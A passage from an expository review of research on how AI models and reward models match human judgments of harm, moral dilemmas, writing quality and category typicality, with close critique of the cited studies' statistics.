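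One hundred people in the United States rated the harmfulness of all 150 requests from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer to each. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100.

DeepSeek's levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings. People disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high range, from levels 0.4 to 0.8.

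The 0.59 is not directly comparable with the 0.95 from 2023, because bunching the requests in the middle of the scale lowers the correlation and including clear cases raises it. If the levels had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, with people's ratings scattered around them to the same extent, the correlation would have been roughly 0.79. If half the requests had been at level 0 and half at level 1, it would have been about 0.90.

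DeepSeek was also writing requests to a given level, not rating finished ones. It set the levels separately for each topic, so a request for fake reviews of a café could be at level 1 alongside the guide to gun smuggling. The final set contains at most two versions of any original request, so nearly all its comparisons are between topics. Some of the mismatch probably reflects differences between topics that the levels weren't designed to capture.

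The raters also saw six unambiguous requests from other datasets as baselines. They gave the three harmful ones an average of 92 and the three benign ones an average of 7. Any model that could tell the two groups apart would have correlated almost perfectly with people on these six.

Li and colleagues examined which features of a request predicted its ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests linked to direct dangers such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, and lower ratings to those linked to psychological or social harm. A model of harm would have to weight each kind of harm as people do, as well as recognise it.

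### What counts as a small error?

Li and colleagues used 100 of the requests as examples and tested how well models could predict the ratings of the other 50. They divided the ratings by 100 and measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with newer models. The table combines results from both papers. WildGuard is a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters.

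| Predictor | Same score for everyone | Separate score for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible single score | 0.206 | |
| GPT-5.4, shown example ratings | 0.228 | 0.176 |
| Kimi-K3, shown example ratings | 0.235 | 0.168 |
| GPT-5, shown example ratings | 0.256 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4.1, unaided | 0.263 | |
| WildGuard, probabilities | 0.364 | |
| Random guesses | 0.386 | |
| WildGuard, yes-or-no labels | 0.403 | |

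Models that were given examples saw people's average ratings in the first column and, in the second, the ratings of the person whose judgments they had to predict.

For the scores in the first column, which they call "aggregated", Li and colleagues compared every prediction with each individual's rating rather than with the average rating. They averaged the errors for each person and then averaged across people. When people disagree about a request, no single prediction can have zero error on this measure. One request, about covertly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities, received ratings from 0 to 100, with an average of 51.

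Shi and colleagues calculated the lowest error that any single score per request could achieve. They predicted the median of the actual ratings for each request, because the median minimises the average distance to a set of numbers, and got an error of 0.206. Predicting the true mean instead would give the same or a slightly higher error. For example, the five ratings of "He's in a better place now" have a median of 85, and their average distance from it is 29 points. Their average distance from the mean, 60, is 34 points.

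Most of GPT-4.1's error of 0.263, or about 26 points on a 100-point scale, comes from disagreement among the raters. GPT-4.1 was only 0.057 above the minimum error this disagreement allows, and GPT-5.4 was 0.022 above it.

However, a model's error can be only slightly above the minimum even when its ratings are far from the typical person's. Predicting 60 for "He's in a better place now" is 25 points away from the median but adds only 5 points to the error, because the prediction is further from some raters but closer to others. The same 25-point mistake on "Sorry for your loss", whose ratings are close together, could add 19 points. On requests that divide people, this measure therefore barely penalises errors of degree. Comparing predictions with each request's median would test degree more directly, but neither paper reports that.

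Training directly on human ratings did not reduce the model's error. Shi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce comparisons made by a panel of AI judges, and its error was 0.228, the same as GPT-5.4's. When they trained it on people's ratings of the 100 example requests instead, its error was 0.230.

### Why a yes-or-no label can do worse than chance

To compare WildGuard's labels with ratings, the researchers counted "harmless" as 0 and "harmful" as 1. If a person rates a request 0.5, either label is off by 0.5. A random guess between 0 and 1 is off by only 0.25 on average, because it often lands near the middle. For any rating *y*, the average error of a random guess is

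¼ + (*y* − ½)²

When a classifier's 0 or 1 label is on the same side of the midpoint as the human rating *y*, its error is *y* or 1 − *y*, whichever is smaller. This is smaller than the random guess's error only if the rating is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. A classifier could therefore sort every moderately harmful request correctly and still have a larger error than chance.

This doesn't fully explain WildGuard's result. If the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their error of 0.386 implies that people's ratings had an average squared distance of 0.136 from the middle. No rating can be more than 0.5 from the middle, so the average distance was at least 0.136 / 0.5 = 0.27. Many individual ratings were therefore far from the middle, even though most of the requests were meant to be borderline. Labels that always matched the side each person chose would have had an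 error of at most 0.23. A single label per request can't match everyone, but WildGuard's error of 0.403 means that its labels were often on the opposite side of the middle from people's ratings.

Always answering 0.5 is a better baseline than random guessing, and by the same calculation its error would have been between 0.27 and 0.37. GPT-4.1 did better than that without seeing any examples, though possibly not by much.

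Using WildGuard's probabilities instead of its labels reduced its error only to 0.364. Li and colleagues argue that safety datasets contain too many clear-cut cases, which would leave a classifier few intermediate ones to learn from. WildGuard's probability also estimates whether a request is harmful, not how harmful it is, so it could correctly be close to 1 for a mildly harmful request that people rate around 0.3.

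### Predicting one person's ratings

GPT-5's error was 0.256 when it saw average ratings and 0.195 when it saw one person's ratings. The second error is below 0.206, the lowest possible when predicting a single score for everyone. The newer models in the table had even lower errors.

Some of this improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale. The four raters in the disability study by Kim and colleagues ranked categories of harm almost identically, although some were much harsher than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such differences by fitting a line for each rater:

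rating = slope × model's score + offset

The offset captures how harsh a rater is, and the slope captures how widely their ratings range. If someone has given only a few ratings, their line could be far off, so Raj pulls it towards the average rater's line, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable.

This correction reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms and by 8.6% on PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, compared with using one line for everyone. Raj used root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. Most of the PRISM improvement came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the model's scores so that they no longer matched the answers. The correction also leaves the order of the scores unchanged as long as a rater's slope is positive. A model can thus predict a person's ratings better without learning anything about which requests that person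 finds worse.

Giving GPT-5 a person's own ratings instead of averages reduced its error by 24%. The two studies used different models and measures, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 learned more than how harshly each person rates.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings less accurately from a written summary of their values (an error of 0.233) than from the ratings that another copy of GPT-4.1 had used to write the summary (0.196). The summary may leave out how harshly the person rates. Demographic and psychological traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal tended to give lower ones.

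People do not rate harm consistently enough for a model to predict individual ratings with zero error, which Shi and colleagues list as the lowest possible. Ghafouri and colleagues studied repeated harm ratings from PluriHarms, and their figures imply that predicting a person's rating of one request from their rating of a similar one would give an average error of at least 7 points. Some of the differences between these ratings may be justified, because PluriHarms can include two versions of a request that DeepSeek wrote to differ in harm. If the differences are mostly inconsistency, Kimi-K3's error of 0.168 is closer to the lowest achievable error than a comparison with zero suggests.

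### Moral dilemmas that divide people

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied judgments of wrongdoing rather than ratings of the harm that might result if an AI answers a request. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each reply gives a verdict and a reason. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 verdicts each.

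Models might have seen the original posts in training. They also tended to side with the narrator, matching people well when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator but much less well when over 90% condemned them. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's usual framing, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the same model did not recognise as coming from the forum in any of three checks. On these retellings, models matched people about equally well in both cases.

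The researchers asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it, using random sampling so that its answers could vary. They then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from the model. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers called an action acceptable, the difference was 0.30. With only two possible verdicts, this difference equals the total variation distance. It measures how closely a model matches the split in human verdicts, but doesn't capture how wrong each person thinks the action was.

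The average difference between model and human judgments was about 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the better Claude models and 0.31 to 0.34 for the others. Pooling answers from all the models reduced the difference to 0.22. The match was close when people largely agreed and became steadily worse as consensus weakened. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the difference rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.30 for the pooled answers. Even the best models often gave nearly the same verdict every time.

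The dataset has equal numbers of dilemmas at each of five levels of consensus, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%.

| | Most divided fifth | Most agreed fifth | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split verdicts 50:50 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Always give the majority's verdict | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The GPT models' overall difference of 0.25 is thus no better than either strategy could achieve. Their results by level of consensus look much more like those of the second strategy. They generally identified the majority's verdict but gave little indication of how large the majority was. This is a serious weakness in a source of moral advice because, as Russo and colleagues point out, people probably want advice most when the answer isn't obvious.

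Some of the variation in the models' answers also came from sampling. When sampling was turned off, so that the model always gave its most probable answer, GPT-4o-mini's average difference rose from 0.25 to 0.34. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have had an average difference of at most 0.30, so GPT-4o-mini must sometimes have given the minority's verdict. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

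The models also gave less varied reasons than people did. The ten values that models mentioned most often, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Russo and colleagues tried to broaden the models' judgments by giving them a different set of values for each answer, drawn from the values people mention when discussing similar topics. The average difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

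These results suggest that models can produce a more human range of verdicts than they do by default, but the size of the improvement needs confirming. With about 32 human verdicts and 32 model answers per dilemma, chance alone would make the human and model shares differ by about 0.08 on average, even if the model matched the wider population exactly. On the most divided dilemmas, the reported difference was only 0.05, which is smaller than the difference of about 0.07 that random variation in 32 answers should produce even if the model's underlying probabilities exactly matched the recorded human shares.

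## Can reward models judge writing when neither text contains an error?

A reward model can do well on many benchmarks by spotting mistakes, such as an answer that ignores the instructions, without judging how good the writing is. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts. The texts span eight genres, from fiction to advertising copy, and respond to prompts such as a request for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator.

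Twenty language models wrote five texts for each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then rated the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and fit to publish, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic and 0 fundamentally flawed. Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the ratings were at least one point apart and the lengths were not too different. In the English pairs, the preferred text averaged 2.9 and the other 1.6, so the annotators saw a large difference in quality.

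Four reward models that output only a score chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen AI judges, told to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, averaged 53.9%.

Some of the texts probably still contain errors. The guidelines assigned a rating of 1 to texts in the wrong language or with awkward wording, and 1 was the median rating of the rejected Chinese texts. The preferred English texts were also longer, averaging 1,450 words compared with 840 for the rejected ones. But these flaws should have helped a model that detects errors or favours longer texts, which makes the low scores more surprising.

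Some of the individual results behind the averages were clearly not guesses. One score-only model, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6% in English, almost nine standard errors above chance. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 AI judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%. The percentages imply that this genre has 23 pairs, so those three judges agreed with the annotators on only four. A judge guessing at random would do that badly about once in 800 attempts. The judges may have shared a preference that the annotators didn't, such as one for typical text.

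Chinese poetry and Chinese scripts seem to have only 11 pairs each, so one pair moves a score by nine points, and results on genres this small can't support strong conclusions. Ying and colleagues stress that a single model's accuracy can range from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but on Chinese poetry those figures mean two and nine correct pairs out of 11.

### The 81.8% result

Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding. The 81.8% is the English result of one such model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three models of this kind average 64.6% across both languages.

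Even that one result is doubtful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists the same model at 59.8%, in a table whose figures for several other models match the English results exactly. The model's reported score on English scripts, 85.9%, also seems impossible, because with 23 pairs, 19 correct choices would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%.

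The score-only results also probably contain a copying error in one row. Nvidia's AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and the general-purpose Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and scores of 48.0% and 49.0% in the other. Two such different models are very unlikely to match so closely. The January 2026 revision still contains both rows.

Leaving out both rows raises the score-only average to 54.7%. Replacing 81.8% with 59.8% lowers the average for the reasoning models to 60.9%. With both changes, the gap between the two kinds of model is about 6 points instead of 29.

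### Newer AI judges on the same pairs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge picks whichever text comes first, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. The last column uses this to estimate how accurate each judge was on the pairs where its choice didn't depend on the order.

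| AI judge | Accuracy | Choice changed with order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | about 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | about 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | about 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | about 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | about 68% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice usually depended on the order of the two texts. When it didn't, DeepSeek was often right, perhaps because those pairs were easier. Kimi was consistent but often disagreed with the annotators. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% and barely changed that of the other models in the table. With 263 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The test dates from June 2026, so it leaves out the strongest models of late 2026.

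### Training on stories that readers voted for

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. They also used only pairs in which the winner was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

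A score-only reward model built on Llama, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 43,827 pairs of stories from one forum, all from before 2023. On 2,480 newer pairs, it chose the winner 78% of the time. Among AI judges not trained on these pairs, a Llama model of the same size scored 58%, and the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. Score-only models can therefore learn to compare stories, at least by the forum's standards.

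Those standards are LitBench's weakness. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on humour, time of posting and the author's reputation, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. In the 2026 version of *LitBench*, they fitted a simple model to 32 automatically discovered features of the stories to see what voters reward. The model predicted 61.2% of the winners. Among the features they list, sustained first-person narration had the largest weight, and it counted against a story. That penalty looks more like the taste of a particular audience than a response to a fault in the writing.

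The reward model's training carried over poorly to AI-written text. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. People chose the top-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. Five other tests of writing quality mostly compare edited versions of AI-written text. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

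### Does it help to reason before scoring?

Ying and colleagues suggest that judging writing may require a model to reason before it decides. Other comparisons point the other way.

| Test | Score only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench, as reported | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, with the changes above | 54.7% | 60.9% |
| LitBench | 78% | 72% |
| *Writing-Zero*, creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
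| *RMGAP*, writing | 67.7% | 62.4% |

LitBench offers the fairest comparison, because Fein and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same pairs. They also trained models to name the better story without explaining why, and these did about as well as the score-only models. Models trained to write out reasons first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, were less accurate. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), the reasoning model had much less training data than the score-only one. *RMGAP* (2026) compares models that differ in other ways, and suggests that the length of the texts may distract models that write out a judgment.

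It is also unclear whether reasoning helps AI judges. In Ying and colleagues' tests, judges designed for reasoning did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.9% when they turned on its thinking mode, an increase that could be due to chance.

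The reasoning might help more if it were better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a model choosing between two answers can easily reach the right verdict through a bad argument. Training that rewards only the verdict then reinforces the argument too. Their method uses 12,000 pairs for which people had written critiques. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then checks the reward model's critique against the list and counts the points the critique gets right (*m*), leaves out (*u*) and gets wrong (*e*). If the verdict is correct, the critique earns a bonus proportional to

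2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point counts against the score twice as heavily as a missing one, so padding a critique with guesses doesn't help.

With Gemma 3 12B, the full method scored 69.6% on LitBench. Removing the bonus lowered this to 67.2%, almost the same as Gemma's 67.0% before training. On a separate test of writing quality, the bonus raised accuracy from 62.1% to 65.2%. Better reasoning therefore seems to help a little, but the LitBench score is still well below the 78% of the score-only model that Fein and colleagues trained only on stories.

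### Everyday requests with two acceptable answers

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers more than literary writing. It uses 10,794 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which users made creative or everyday requests that didn't call for technical accuracy. Two annotators checked 50 of these and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

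Seven reward models matched users' choices in 60.0% to 68.7% of the test pairs. They scored 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mainly tests correctness. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because most RewardBench 2 questions require picking the best of four answers, where guessing scores 25%. But models that did better on one test generally did better on the other (correlation 0.82). Three more points on RewardBench 2 went with about one more point on everyday requests.

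### Errors, training data or taste?

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, because such models reach 95% on RewardBench but only 52.7% on the study's own pairs. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than the presence of errors, including their prompts and kinds of text. A direct test would insert errors into one text of each pair and measure how much accuracy rose, but none of these studies did this. The correlation in Jia and colleagues' results also suggests that detecting errors and judging quality are not entirely separate skills.

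Experiments better support the explanation that reward models lack suitable training data. In *Writing-Zero*, a score-only model trained on writing preferences scored 64.7% on creative writing, while the general-purpose Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 56.4%. Skywork scored slightly higher on RewardBench (94.3% versus 92.9%), so the writing-trained model's advantage didn't come from greater general ability. LitBench shows an even larger benefit from training on stories, but also that this benefit can be narrow.

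More data may not help if people's tastes differ too much for one score to represent them. Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their comparisons, and its average accuracy on new pairs rose from 62% to 63%. Each of their labels records one user's choice, and another user might have chosen the other answer. The votes in LitBench combine many readers' opinions, which gives a model a more consistent preference to learn. But LitBench also has more than four times as many training pairs, so the difference in results only suggests that varied tastes are the cause.

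Jia and colleagues also tested how well a model chooses between answers when it is told which preference to apply. GPT-4o read each pair and wrote criteria that would favour each answer, such as a preference for concise responses. GPT-4.1 picked the user's choice about 95% of the time when given the criteria that favoured it, and the other answer about 89% of the time when given the opposing criteria. Models can therefore recognise qualities such as concision and detail even when they can't predict which of them a user wants. The test is partly circular, though, because GPT-4o saw both answers when it wrote the criteria, and nobody asked the users what they had wanted.

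Differences in taste explain the results on WritingPreferenceBench less convincingly, because its annotators had trained together on one scale. On every pair, at least two of the three annotators agreed with the label, so their individual judgments matched the labels at least 67% of the time. New readers could agree with the labels less often, because Ying and colleagues used the same annotators' ratings to select the pairs.

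## Do models treat some cases as more typical than others, as people do?

The text to Ana about the cat is very kind but atypical, while "Sorry for your loss" is a typical condolence that is only moderately kind. A model that has mainly learned what kind messages usually look like could score the condolence as kinder. So far, researchers testing for humanlike typicality judgments have mostly studied general language models and image models, often using categories such as birds and furniture. Their results still matter for reward models, because developers build those from general language models.

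### Birds, fruit and furniture

Researchers can ask a model for typicality ratings, as Rosch asked people, or measure the probability it gives to a sentence such as "A robin is a bird". They can also look at its internal representations. Each layer of a language model converts a text into long lists of numbers, and the next layer works from those lists. If a list gives the coordinates of a point, one can check whether the point for "robin" is closer to the centre of the birds than the point for "penguin" is. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

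cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues reported that an image classifier's confidence in its label correlated with how typical people judged the image to be. In 2020 Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths combined the internal representations of image networks with psychologists' models of categorisation to predict how people classify photographs.

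Language models matched people less well. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) compared models with Rosch's typicality ratings of 565 items in ten categories. They gave each model prompts such as "A robin is a" and measured the probability that the next word was "bird". Larger models generally matched people's ratings better. But a simple program that had only memorised sequences of up to five words from Wikipedia did almost as well as several of the smaller neural networks, so part of the match probably came from common phrases.

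Misra and colleagues also tested whether typicality affects what models infer. People are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. The researchers gave models the premise "robins can dax", using an invented verb, and measured the probability of "all birds can dax". The models tended to repeat "can dax" whatever category came before it. This tendency and a sensitivity to individual words together explained 43% of the variation in the scores. After the researchers corrected for both, the models still matched people only modestly.

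*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) covers 27 categories and measures an item's typicality in a model by how close it is to the average of its category's members. For the human measure, 250 people named as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, and an item counted as more typical if more people named it. Language models matched the human data much better than image models did. GloVe, an early method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did nearly as well as the best language models.

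*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, covering over 40 models and 1,049 items from experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The test compared each model's representation of an item with its representation of the category's name.

The table shows how well each measure of typicality matched people's judgments. The last row comes from a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman, which Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*.

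| Measure of typicality in the model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Probability of the category word | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Closeness to the average member, language models | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Closeness to the average member, image models | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Closeness to the category's name | below 0.2 for most models |
| Ratings by ChatGPT | 0.60 to 0.64 |

The rows show that a low correlation on one measure is weak evidence that a model lacks information about typicality. The figures for closeness to the category's name use static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each word before it does any processing. A model whose static embeddings match human judgments poorly could still work out which birds are typical when someone asks. The rows don't show which method is best, because they differ in their models, items and human data.

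In the study by Vemuri and colleagues, combining a language model with an image model raised the best correlation from 0.43 to 0.50. However, they fitted the combination to the same human data they tested it on, and adding a second predictor can't make such a fit worse. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that pictures provide information missing from text.

Shani and colleagues also tested whether models group items into the same categories as people. They clustered the items using only the models' representations and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, so they captured the categories much better than typicality within them. The layers that best separated the categories matched human typicality even less well than the static embeddings did, so they may not be the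 best layers in which to look for typicality.

People are more certain about typical items. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports the same pattern in masked models, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. Models that predict text from left to right, as chatbots do, were less certain about typical items, even though they assigned higher probabilities to more typical ones. A model can therefore rank items as people do without matching how certain people are about them.

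### Prototype, exemplar or boundary?

A model's typicality scores may match people's judgments poorly because the model represents the items differently, or because the researchers used the wrong rule to turn its representations into typicality. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, varied the representations and the rule separately.

The researchers took representations of photographs from five image models of similar design that were trained on different tasks, such as naming objects or matching pictures to captions. They applied three scoring rules to each model's representations, based on the prototype, exemplar and boundary accounts of categories, for a total of 15 combinations. The prototype rule gives the highest scores to images closest to their category's average, the exemplar rule to images near many remembered images, and the boundary rule to images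 far from the other categories.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. Inbar and Golan used 785 of its categories, each judged by at least 30 people. If picture *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, the predicted probability that someone picks *i* as most typical and *j* as least typical is

P(*i* most, *j* least) ∝ *e*^(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

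There are 20 possible answers, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The best combination, a prototype rule applied to a model that had learned to name objects, was right 15.3% of the time. Predicting one person's answers from everyone else's gave a ceiling of 32.75%. The best combination therefore got about 37% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

The prototype rule's lead was too small to settle the debate, because no combination was significantly better than all the others. The combinations did predict different answers. When Inbar and Golan generated artificial answers from one combination, only that combination reached the ceiling. If any of the 15 combinations described people correctly, it should have come much closer to the ceiling on the real answers.

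The boundary rule was clearly the best at naming an image's category, but it was no better than the others at predicting typicality. The same could be true of a safety classifier, since it can learn to sort requests into harmful and harmless without learning which harmful requests are typical.

### Kinds of dog

Pedrotti and colleagues tested whether models order the members of narrower categories as people do. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples from 187 everyday categories, such as dogs, and gave eight language models a similar task. For dogs, the five examples that came to mind most readily for people were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The model NeMo-12B listed three of these, along with the beagle and the Siberian husky.

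Dogs were one of NeMo's better categories. Across all 187 categories, NeMo's top five shared 24% of their entries with people's top five, and the other models' shared less. It is hard to tell how poor this is without knowing how much the lists of two groups of Italians would overlap. The researchers also counted only exact matches of wording.

A second test compared the probabilities models give to examples, instead of asking the models to produce them. The researchers took the examples that came to people's minds most and least readily in each category and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability in a sentence like "A labrador is a type of dog". Guessing would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model overall, was right for 70% of the pairs that were furthest apart in people's lists. It was right for 59% of the closest pairs, but there were only 57 of those,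 so that result could easily be luck.

Given up to ten examples from a category, six of the same eight models picked the right category out of 187 at least 93% of the time. This is easier than it sounds because the examples often contain the category's name, as "Christmas fir" does.

Both this study and the one by Vemuri and colleagues estimate typicality from how readily people think of an item. Items that come to mind readily are usually typical, but people may think of a common item first even if they would not rate it as the best example. None of these everyday tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

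### Two studies of typicality in moral categories

Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, applied prototype theory to morality. They compared the internal representations of 23 language models with 251,000 "moral vectors", which are lists of numbers built from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday social and moral norms. They report that the models failed to distinguish opposed moral categories or to capture finer degrees of typicality within each category. The problem persisted in larger models, in different architectures, and after training meant to align models with human values.

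They then changed the internal structure of one model, Qwen3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to isolate features with a moral meaning. They then adjusted the relations between these features to match those between the moral vectors. The changed model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial prompts.

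In September, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training models on the same 251,334 moral annotations in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. Ordinary training taught models to give the intended moral judgments as answers. The alternative, which the researchers call representational similarity optimization, trained only the models' internal representations, to give them the same category structure as the human judgments.

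| | Training on answers | Training on internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments the model states | learned as intended | more modest improvement |
| Internal category structure | largely unchanged | reorganised |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | worse | consistently better |

People easily recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. The researchers explain this with prototype theory, which holds that people compare the new case with a central one. On their account, a model that lacks central cases may have learned which answers go with familiar requests but have nothing to compare an unfamiliar one with.

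The experiment matters because a test of stated judgments would have ranked the less safe kind of training higher. Both kinds used the same annotations, so better data can't explain the result. But the comparison can't by itself show that typicality made the difference. Training on internal structure could also help by separating the moral categories more clearly, or by causing less disruption to the parts of the model that produce answers. Repeating the experiment with the typicality values shuffled within each category would test this, because if the models became just as robust, typicality would not be the reason.

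### Studies that do find moral structure

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes to a more favourable view after looking inside 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses a version of moral foundations theory that divides moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each foundation, they gave the models about 200 short scenarios and recorded the internal representation *h* at the last token, the final piece of text the model reads. Subtracting the average representation of a set of contrasting scenarios gave a direction *v*:

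*v* = average *h* for the foundation − average *h* for the contrast

After scaling *v* to length 1, they could score any new text by *v*·*h*, which measures how far the text's representation *h* lies along *v*. They scored Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral foundation. For all five foundations, the labelled posts scored significantly higher than a baseline of social norms in all seven models that had not yet been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The structure therefore came from predicting text, before any training on human preferences.

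The differences were modest, however, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even though the researchers used the layer where each difference was largest. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random post about the foundation would outscore a random baseline text about 55% of the time at the bottom of that range and 69% at the top. A model's direction for sanctity, for example, reflects something that people also see in the posts, but it is a poor guide to any single post.

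Yu and colleagues also showed that models use these directions. Adding a foundation's direction to a model's internal activity shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire towards that foundation, and subtracting it shifted them away. The shift was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how the moral foundations relate to each other. He studied six foundations, adding liberty to the other five, in three small models without instruction tuning. For each foundation, he trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representation, to distinguish moral sentences from otherwise similar neutral ones. Each probe defines a direction in the model's representation space.

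At a typical middle layer of the smallest model, the directions for the six moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. The average would be near 1 if the model used a single direction for everything moral, and near 0 if the six directions were unrelated. Six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average similarity of only 0.013. The moral directions therefore overlap but remain distinct. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the overlap may reflect emotional charge instead of morality, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones.

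His probes were nearly perfect at their best layers, while the Reddit posts were only weakly separated. The two studies used different methods and models, but the texts probably explain part of the gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each sentence for the probes to illustrate one foundation and Reddit users wrote their posts for other reasons.

### When one kind of good affects another

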